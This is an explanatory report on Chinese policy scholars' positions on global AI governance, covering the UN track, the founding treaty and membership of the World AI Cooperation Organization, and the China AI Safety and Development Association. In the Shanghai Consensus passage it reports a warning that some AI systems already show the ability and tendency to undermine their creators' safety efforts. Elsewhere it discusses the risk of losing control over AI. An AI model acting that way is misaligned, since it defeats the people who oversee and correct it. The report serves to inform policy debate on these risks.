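# Chinese AI safety researchers and policy scholars on global AI governance and the World AI Cooperation Organization

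## The scholars, the UN bodies and the founding of WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for artificial intelligence based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No single institution makes rules for AI across borders. The European Union has its AI Act, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) has a recommendation, the Council of Europe has a convention, and the United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for governments. "Global AI governance" is a loose name for all of these.

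Chinese officials and scholars have long wanted global AI rules to come chiefly from the UN, which they call the "main channel" (主渠道). WAICO stands outside the UN system, so scholars who defend this position now have to explain how WAICO fits with it, and critics abroad doubt that it does. Other governments have set up AI safety institutes to study the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In China, a network of institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as the counterpart to these institutes.

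### Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan

Xue Lan is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and dean of its institute for the international governance of AI. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology appointed him to lead its national expert committee on AI governance, which wrote China's first official AI principles that year.

Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He belongs to the same national committee as Xue, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body on AI.

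Zhang Linghan is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, where she studies the regulation of data and algorithms. She sat on the UN advisory body and led a group of academics who published an unofficial draft AI law for China in 2024.

### The UN track

The UN's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation proposed the advisory body, with members drawn from governments, companies and universities. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it in October 2023, and it finished its work in September 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in Chinese as the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024). According to a note at the front, members served in a personal capacity, the text reflects a majority consensus, and nobody had to endorse every point. Zeng's and Zhang's membership is therefore evidence of what two Chinese scholars could broadly accept, but it did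 not commit Beijing to anything.

The advisers recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. They also recommended a capacity-building network and a global fund to support it. Capacity building here means help with training, computing power, models and institutions so that poorer countries can use and govern AI. According to Caixin Global, Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined the network and that the UN would soon put forward a plan for the fund.

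Member states quickly committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The Assembly set the terms of reference for both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, co-chair it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarises the panel's first report. The panel estimated that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also found that the size of software task AI agents can handle doubles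 every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought that advice would politicise the evidence.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, handles advice and bargaining. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, this was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN members, and companies, civil society groups and academics also took part. Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. This split matters for WAICO because the training and technology it offers poorer states are what governments asked for.

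The UN bodies are also rather fragile. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that none of these UN initiatives can lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. His tone is polemical (he calls the UN's discussions "meaningless"), but his legal point holds for the two bodies as they stand, since the panel gathers evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion.

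### From the 2023 Initiative to the signing

In October 2023, the same month Guterres convened his advisers, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The initiative is a short list of principles, including respect for national sovereignty, opposition to exclusive blocs and a larger voice for developing countries. In it, China also declared its support for discussions within the UN framework about setting up an international body to govern AI. China set up WAICO outside that framework less than three years later.

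The change became visible in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai. The conference had two main outcomes, both covered in the *Special Edition* of a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety whose staff attended the opening. One was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 proposals. Its safety provisions are fairly specific: shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for exchanging information on threats, more funding for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), and technical safety guidelines for open-source developers. The plan relies on the UN for institutions and calls for the panel and the dialogue to start early. Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect, because it was issued by the conference rather than the central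 government and no ministry or agency had public responsibility for carrying it out.

The other was the proposal for WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, announced in his opening speech. Official media then published a brief notice that gave Shanghai as the tentative headquarters and listed three goals: to deepen cooperation on innovation, to bridge the "AI divide" between countries, and to coordinate governance so that AI remains beneficial. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help with the initial design. Concordia AI judged at the time that the plan had too little detail to assess.

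Xi took up the proposal himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting. Preparations had sped up by June 2026, according to a Xinhua report carried in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, on the eve of that year's WAIC and ten days after the UN dialogue opened in Geneva. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan attended, as did Guterres, although WAICO is not a UN body. The next day Xi told the conference that WAICO had been established. According to Caixin Global, he also promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres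 with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office of WAICO for Central Asia.

### What the agreement provides

The official account of WAICO's purpose, legal status and seat is short. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Neither this announcement nor China's later decision to ratify reproduces the treaty. Magliveras gives the most detailed public account of the treaty's rules, going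 through the main articles and quoting from some of them.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope (Article 3) | Civilian AI only |
| Organs (Articles 5 and 6) | A Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat; the Council may add subsidiary bodies |
| Voting (Article 7) | Quorum of two-thirds of all members; consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Funding (Article 9) | Annual dues from members, income from projects, and outside contributions that the Council approves |
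| Membership (Article 10) | Open to all states; the Council approves applications |
| Entry into force (Article 15) | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | Written notice of at least one year |

Three of the four purposes in Article 2 concern the development of AI, cooperation and access to the technology. The fourth is to address risks together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Under the more concrete functions in Article 3, WAICO is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help with capacity building, align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source software. It is also to cooperate with other international organisations and promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", which is the text's main link to the main-channel formula.

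This list of functions includes nothing like the shared safety tests or the exchange of threat information in the 2025 Action Plan, and nothing specific on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The Council could perhaps take up such work under the general purpose of addressing risks, but the treaty, as Magliveras describes it, does not require it to.

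By his account, no member has a veto and votes are not weighted, so China formally has one vote like every other member. He worries about how few states could make a decision. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and he calculates that 13 votes would then be enough, though the correct figure is 14 because two-thirds of 20 is just over 13. He also warns that if the organisation starts work with only three members, two could meet and one could pass a decision alone. On the usual reading of "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, this could happen only if the other member abstained. His broader concern still holds, because the organisation needs only three ratifications and so could start work early with very few members.

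The funding rules are also flexible. Members will pay on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may take their level of development into account. Companies, individuals, governments and other international organisations may also contribute, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. The Council still has to settle in its own regulations how much each member owes and what powers its elected chair has.

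### Members and ratification

The first signatories are overwhelmingly from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America to which China mainly addresses its proposals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian states, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Four of the Asian states are former Soviet republics, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, names as Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Neither the United States nor any EU country is among the named signatories.

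WAICO is not quite a closed camp, since at least one founding member has also joined an American-led initiative. Tanner and colleagues record that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before the WAICO signing.

Eight more states signed within about two weeks: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total from 29 to 37, but in November the Foreign Ministry spoke of 38 founding members. Either one more state signed without much publicity, or the ministry had not counted China among the original 29. China is still recruiting, and in early November Wang Yi invited more countries of the Mekong region to join, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs'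 *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026).

Signing a treaty of this kind, however, is mostly a statement of intent. A state is bound once it ratifies, usually through its parliament, and ratification of the WAICO agreement has barely begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a single-sentence decision, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify. Xinhua's reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote him as calling this a sign of China's commitment to the "preparatory process". He promised to push for the organisation to start operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

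His choice of words fits the legal position. No report of a second ratification had appeared in English or Chinese by early December 2026. Unless one has gone unnoticed, the agreement has only one of the three ratifications it needs to enter into force, and WAICO's 38 founding members have not yet legally established it.

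## Does WAICO support the United Nations or compete with it?

The day after the signing, a reporter from the Chinese news site The Paper asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian how WAICO relates to the UN's work on AI. According to Webull (2026), Lin listed what China had done for AI governance at the UN and said that China and its partners would follow the purposes of the UN Charter. He did not say which tasks belong to which organisation. A few Chinese scholars have tried to define that division, while others who have said a good deal about the UN seem never to have mentioned WAICO in public.

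### Xue Lan's division of labour

Xue Lan makes the clearest case that WAICO and the UN are compatible. In a July 2026 interview with the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he called the idea that WAICO is meant to replace the UN "a complete misconception". He argued that the UN, with 193 members, has legitimacy and the power to convene, and that a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But many issues then need concrete action, and he sees that as WAICO's role.

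This argument has some force because the UN's panel and dialogue cannot make binding rules, its global fund for AI does not exist yet, and governments in the Geneva consultations put capacity building first. A smaller group of willing states could start training people and sharing models without waiting for all 193 members to agree on how. Xue also acknowledged that China would benefit, since its companies could find growth abroad by deploying AI systems and building infrastructure, and applications that partner countries develop could improve the use of AI in China.

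The division between UN legitimacy and WAICO action is less clear than he suggests. The UN already does a lot of practical work. In *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, cite a UN count of 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies, up 79% from a year earlier. WAICO's role also extends beyond practical work, since its treaty gives it the job of aligning governance rules and technical standards.

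Xue himself has explained why that second job could be a problem. In another People's Daily conversation, covered in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, he backed the UN as the main channel and encouraged other forums alongside it. He also complained that existing bodies, such as the UN and the OECD, overlap and even conflict, so that countries face a "maze of rules" that is expensive to follow. If WAICO starts writing its own standards, the complaint will apply to it too.

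He made a related point to the UN in March 2026, at a consultation for the Global Dialogue. *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, summarises his remarks. He asked for national and regional approaches to be made interoperable, meaning a company or regulator could work across them without starting again each time. He also described controlling risk and promoting development as parts of one agenda.

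Xue divides AI risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. Loss of control concerns him most, and he thinks both it and misuse have already begun to appear. He said humans must keep ultimate control and avoid a stage where AI improves itself with no engineers involved. He did not say in the interview whether the UN or WAICO should deal with these risks. His account of WAICO, the new institution he favours, is about spreading technology and has little to do with loss of control.

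His World AI Capacity Index brings the two a little closer. He presented a consultation draft in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The index covers 92 countries and defines AI capacity as the ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It scores regulatory capacity and strategic governance as well as the creation and spread of technology. Xue's team found that AI development is outpacing governance in many countries. By this measure, a programme that supplied only models and data centres would leave out the regulatory and governance capacity a country also needs.

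### Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan

Zeng Yi has proposed several roles for the UN over the years. Concordia AI (2024) reported that at a Shanghai forum in July 2024 he called for a central UN office for AI, similar to the EU's AI Office. By October 2025, he was stressing that no one platform can solve every problem. He said in a television programme covered by CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that the UN's role is to inspire different mechanisms so that each organisation can contribute.

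Zeng gave his fullest account in a lecture at Peking University the following month. According to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he called the UN the only legitimate institution for representing all countries fairly, despite its inefficiency and shortage of resources. He thinks it should coordinate other efforts and not replace them, which would leave room for something like WAICO. But he also said that all countries are entitled to support "under the UN framework" to build their own data centres and datasets, which is close to the work China now wants WAICO to do.

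Zeng also co-led the most detailed Chinese-hosted proposal for governing frontier AI through the UN. His partner was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and around 40 experts contributed. They wrote it for a committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the report, which came out in November 2025. The experts objected that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models, and they proposed a UN-centred system with wider participation:

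- Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in areas such as missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- They would share testing tools and platforms so that they could warn each other early.
- When someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols would allow for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models.

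The publicly known parts of WAICO's treaty provide for none of this. Zeng's committee thinks global governance lacks a shared way to notice and stop a disaster, while Xue thinks it has too little practical delivery. The committee's ideas have made little political progress. Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

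Zhang Linghan supports the UN just as firmly but has explained her position in less detail in public. Soon after joining the UN advisory body in 2023, she told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that it was too early to say what kind of international regulator countries could build, but she was sure that mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to produce consensus (*Seeking AI cooperation within consensus*, 2023). TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024) quotes her telling a seminar the following June that the UN should be the most important international organisation in AI governance. TIME also describes her as outspoken about regulating military AI, but WAICO and the UN's new panel and dialogue cover only civilian AI.

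Neither Zeng nor Zhang appears to have commented publicly on WAICO by early December 2026. Zeng's preference for many mechanisms under UN coordination is consistent with accepting it. Zhang's statements are consistent with either accepting it or regretting that it is not a UN body.

### The Fudan scholars and Xiao Qian

Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji give the most careful definition of the UN as the "main channel". In their view, the UN's role is to bring scattered mechanisms together, align their norms and guarantee the public interest, while others cooperate with it. This does not give the UN exclusive control, so an organisation outside it is compatible with the definition as long as it contributes to the UN's work.

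They also acknowledge the UN's weaknesses. Its AI bodies overlap and may compete with each other, most of its instruments are voluntary, and the need for consensus limits discussion of sensitive subjects such as military AI. They add that bodies outside the UN, such as the EU, the OECD and the G7, draw attention away from it. They worry most about small groups of like-minded states, which coordinate faster and may lead some members to neglect the UN's agenda. The article appeared in May 2026, ten months after China proposed WAICO, but never mentions it. The writers could reply that WAICO is open to every state and is not an ideological club. But their point about attention concerns limited money, staff and diplomatic time, which an open organisation also uses.

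Their Fudan colleague Yao Xu addresses WAICO directly and concedes more to the doubters than Xue does. In a podcast summarised in the Fudan Development Institute's *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), he called scepticism about WAICO understandable. Developing countries have told him that they want good datasets, computing power, expertise and training. He thinks WAICO's importance will depend on whether it provides such help and stays open instead of becoming a closed bloc. This defence is better than Xue's in one respect, because people will be able to test it in a year or two by checking what WAICO has delivered and to whom.

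In the report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) and a Fudan team that included both Jiangs leave rule-making to the UN and describe WAICO as a cooperation platform for the Global South. They also want companies, research institutes and technical communities to have a place in the system. But under WAICO's treaty, only states can join, although companies may give the organization money.

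Xiao Qian, vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua, came back from the Geneva meetings in July 2026 worried about fragmentation. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) argued that global governance cannot succeed if every country writes an entirely separate rulebook, and that the task now is to move from principles to practice. She mentioned the proposed WAICO only once, as a topic for the coming conference in Shanghai, and did not discuss how it would relate to the UN.

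The scholars agree on the UN's central place, but they want different things from it. Xiao wrote that uses of AI in health care, education and farming are often more immediate for the Global South than debates over frontier models. Yao's team likewise wants China to put development "at the center of AI governance" and to stop security concerns from dominating. Zeng's committee, by contrast, started from threats to human survival. Yao has since suggested that China and the United States could combine development and safety by giving developing countries safety toolkits, evaluation methods and technical help, so that safety rules do not look like new barriers to using the technology. WAICO could provide this help if its Council chose to, which would partly answer the complaint that the organisation has little to do with safety.

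They also differ on how strict global rules can be. Yao's team thinks a single demanding set of rules is unlikely to be feasible soon. They would set firm red lines around dangers to human survival and strategic stability, such as AI attacks on power grids, and let countries' rules vary elsewhere. Zeng also told his audience in Beijing to seek agreement on specific solutions rather than one unified model. But his committee's emergency protocols would have little effect unless governments could make a developer stop, which requires more authority than any current UN body on AI has. Zhang has been wary of organising regulation around risk. At the 2024 Shanghai forum she pointed to the limits of that approach and said China was pursuing a values-based strategy that separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones.

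### The critics

Michael Caster heads the China programme at ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovakia-based institute CEIAS, he describes WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. He thinks it can matter without displacing the UN, because it can bring governments together, train officials and set standards, and its members can then promote what they have learned in more influential forums. He fears they would learn "cyber sovereignty", the view that each state may control its own digital space, in practice without much regard for human rights law. He adds that China already prefers the parts of the UN system where states decide to those where companies and civil society have a say.

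This account of how norms spread is plausible, and it fits the treaty's language on aligning rules and Xi's promise of 5,000 training places, but it is still a prediction. WAICO has published no standards and trained nobody, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now. His point about states and other participants is easier to check, and the treaty's membership rule supports it.

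In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to bring together AI projects that China already runs bilaterally with developing countries, and that people are wrong to see it mainly as a maker of norms. It may serve China by gaining it more partners, opening channels for Chinese AI and building a lasting group of supporters for China's positions at the UN. Norms could then spread through the models and infrastructure, without any need for documents. She also thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing, since some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

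Under her idea of a constituency, WAICO would matter chiefly as a caucus inside the UN, a role that does not fit neatly under either support or competition. China does not seem to need such a caucus badly. By the Fudan team's count, 143 states sponsored or supported China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity building, nearly five times the 29 that signed WAICO's agreement at the founding ceremony. China would also seem unwise to abandon the UN, where it can win far more support than it has so far gathered for WAICO.

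Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with Washington over global AI governance and a way of pushing the Global South towards Chinese technology. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the 2026 conference, she says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not done particularly well. She finds this offer more attractive than most, since many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules that others wrote. But she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she is convinced. The states known to have signed since the founding ceremony have not broadened the membership much.

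### What Guterres said in Shanghai

Defenders of WAICO can point to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and told the conference the next day that WAICO was the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted the phrase, followed by his statement that every nation needs a seat at the table.

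The state news agency ended the quotation there. The United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2026) gives the full text, in which the next sentence says "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Guterres welcomed WAICO while telling his hosts that the UN already has a place where all countries meet. He then asked for full support for the UN's own capacity-building network and its planned fund, and said that human rights must be protected.

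His praise also made the history sound somewhat better than it was, since the 2023 initiative had envisaged a new international body within the UN framework. In July 2025, the month it proposed WAICO, China also joined the other BRICS countries (a group of large emerging economies) in a declaration that, according to the Fudan team, rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance.

Whether WAICO duplicates UN work will depend mostly on capacity building, where its task overlaps with the UN network's. Mehdi Snene, a UN official who works on the network, says in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Mehdi SNENE* (2026) that no single initiative can fill every gap. The need is large enough for both WAICO and the network, and China belongs to both. They would become competitors if China and other donors sent their money and training places to WAICO and left the UN fund empty.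 Neither WAICO nor the fund is operating yet.

### How independent are the scholars?

Most of these scholars have ties to the Chinese state. Xue and Zeng serve on the national AI governance committee, and Zhang is an expert member of technology committees at the industry and public security ministries, according to TIME. In the interview where he defended WAICO, Xue also praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and the Party's ability to learn, often in reply to questions that invited such praise. In arguing for WAICO, he borrows the "action-oriented" principle from China's official Global Governance Initiative. He also describes a division of labour that Lin Jian had not spelled out, but it is consistent with the foreign ministry's position.

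Chinese experts sometimes depart from official policy, most clearly on domestic law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a comprehensive AI law without delay, although the legislature does not treat one as urgent. According to Concordia AI, he also wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. Official views on risk also vary. In November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Xue is more concerned about loss of control than that ranking suggests, but Xi had publicly named the same risk by the time Xue was interviewed.

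On WAICO itself, the scholars depart only slightly from the official position. Xi announced in July that the organisation had been established. Yao said in August that an agreement had been signed at the conference but the organisation had not been formally launched. His description is legally more accurate, and the Foreign Ministry's later references to a "preparatory process" support it. He also treated foreign doubts as reasonable, while Xue treated them as a misunderstanding.

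Zeng's position is further from current policy, though he has never presented it as criticism. The central UN office for AI and UN emergency protocols for frontier models that he favors are closer to what China proposed in 2023 than to what it founded in 2026. None of these scholars has publicly argued that WAICO should have been a UN body, or that China should have put its effort into the UN's network and fund instead. Given China's political setting, little can be inferred from this about their private views. Their agreement that WAICO complements the UN is therefore weak evidence that it does. The more useful parts of their work, such as Xue's warning about overlapping rules and Yao's test of openness and practical help, provide grounds for criticizing WAICO if it goes wrong.

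## The case for cooperation between safety institutes, and China's own association

Countries do not need a treaty to test AI models together. Scientists and safety institutes can compare methods and share findings while the UN looks for money and WAICO waits for ratifications. Some Chinese scholars who want the UN at the centre of AI governance also support this cooperation. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, for example, both helped build CnAISDA.

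### The case Chinese experts make

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre on international security at Tsinghua University. In February 2025 she made the case for cooperation to a foreign audience, in a speech at a side event to the AI Action Summit in Paris and an op-ed for the South China Morning Post. She admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific collaboration while geopolitical tensions lasted, but urged the leading AI powers to keep a space open for work on catastrophic risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses her speech and op-ed and is the fullest account of CnAISDA.

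She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and alter and which many Chinese companies release. Yoshua Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models this way could end in catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Both points can be true, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so finding a flaw after release helps less than finding it before. Institutes therefore have a reason to test open models early, even if Fu is right about transparency.

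Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on a good deal. In July 2025 Fu and Xue Lan signed a "Shanghai Consensus" with Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner. According to Concordia AI, the signatories warned that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked developers for safety assurances and called for verifiable global limits on AI behaviour.

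Singer and colleagues think that ideas about safety can cross borders without a formal agreement between states. Their best example begins at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies pledged to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time. Later that year, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry issued its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This is good evidence that pledges spread, but much weaker evidence that companies changed how they test their models.

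### How China came to have a counterpart

Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. China attended and signed the summit's declaration. A year later, the ten members of a new International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

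Nobody outside seems to know exactly why. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), observers wondered whether Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, whether the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Having no institute helped keep China out of technical discussions and joint tests.

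But Chinese experts had begun to want an institute months before San Francisco. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the US-based scientist Max Tegmark raised it. In July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system, without specifying which risks it would cover. In September Zeng showed a UN audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. So exclusion probably added urgency to a project that some of China's best-connected experts already favoured.

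Singer and colleagues credit Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng in particular. All four had spoken publicly about severe risks. Yao was the most blunt, telling WAIC in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species and would be eliminated if they did nothing.

Several groups also seem to have competed for the role. New safety bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, but none of them became the national institute. CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official Paris summit side event hosted by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

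### Members and the six-point initiative

Eight institutions founded CnAISDA:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutes
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor
- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

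CCID is the surprising member because it has little record in AI and mostly provides services to industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or may represent the "development" side of the association's name. "Development" comes before "safety" in the Chinese name but after it in the English one, perhaps because the two names are meant for different audiences. Zeng's own Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not listed as a member.

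At the launch CnAISDA shared an initiative with six proposals:

1. The UN would be the central platform for consultation, while safety institutes hold talks on common risks and share good practice. Countries would keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
2. Countries would work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
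3. Scientists and governments would agree on risks and red lines and set early-warning thresholds for systems that might cause catastrophe or human extinction. Governments would also spend more on safety research.
4. Research institutes, companies and governments would share information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. Countries would set up research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks, and exchange technical tools.
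6. Leading AI countries would help others build their capacity to govern AI, including platforms for safety testing.

The first proposal reconciles this route with the view of the UN as the main channel, because it assigns consultation to the UN and much of the technical exchange to the institutes. But it does not name anyone with the authority to stop a dangerous model. The Chinese version of the third proposal is a little weaker than the English one because it includes early warnings about catastrophic systems but not thresholds, which would require countries to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

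### Why a network, and what it lacks

A network spared the government from choosing between rival institutions, and it could use experts who already had jobs, laboratories and foreign contacts. It also left Beijing free to decide later how strictly to regulate frontier models. Canada, France and India had also divided the work of a safety institute among existing organisations.

The disadvantage is that CnAISDA has very few resources of its own. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website listed ten experts but no director. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, started with £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff by the time of the Carnegie study. CnAISDA also has no known legal power to make companies hand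 over models for testing.

| Function | UK institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Shows no sign of testing models itself; members such as CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory do |
| Research | Has its own researchers, who work among other things on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe) | Relies on its members' research |
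| Advising government | Works from inside the government | Has no known formal role; its members and experts advise separately |
| Speaking abroad | Combines this with its work at home | Exists mainly for this |

The gap in advising government is smaller than it appears in the table. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and CAICT and CCID answer to a ministry that helps regulate AI. CnAISDA's experts can therefore reach officials without the association, which leaves the association little to do.

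The two differ most in testing. British officials can bring results from their own laboratory to a meeting, while CnAISDA depends on what its members choose to share. Members' results are also hard to compare with foreign ones. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so a Chinese "safety evaluation" may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Members' evaluations range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it produces text that harms the country's image.

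### What it has done since Paris

Singer and colleagues proposed WAIC 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety at the conference and whether concrete commitments followed.

CnAISDA had a prominent place on the programme, organising a three-hour plenary on development and safety. Concordia AI describes it as the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning matters more than a university scientist's would because CAICT evaluates models, drafts standards and advises the government.

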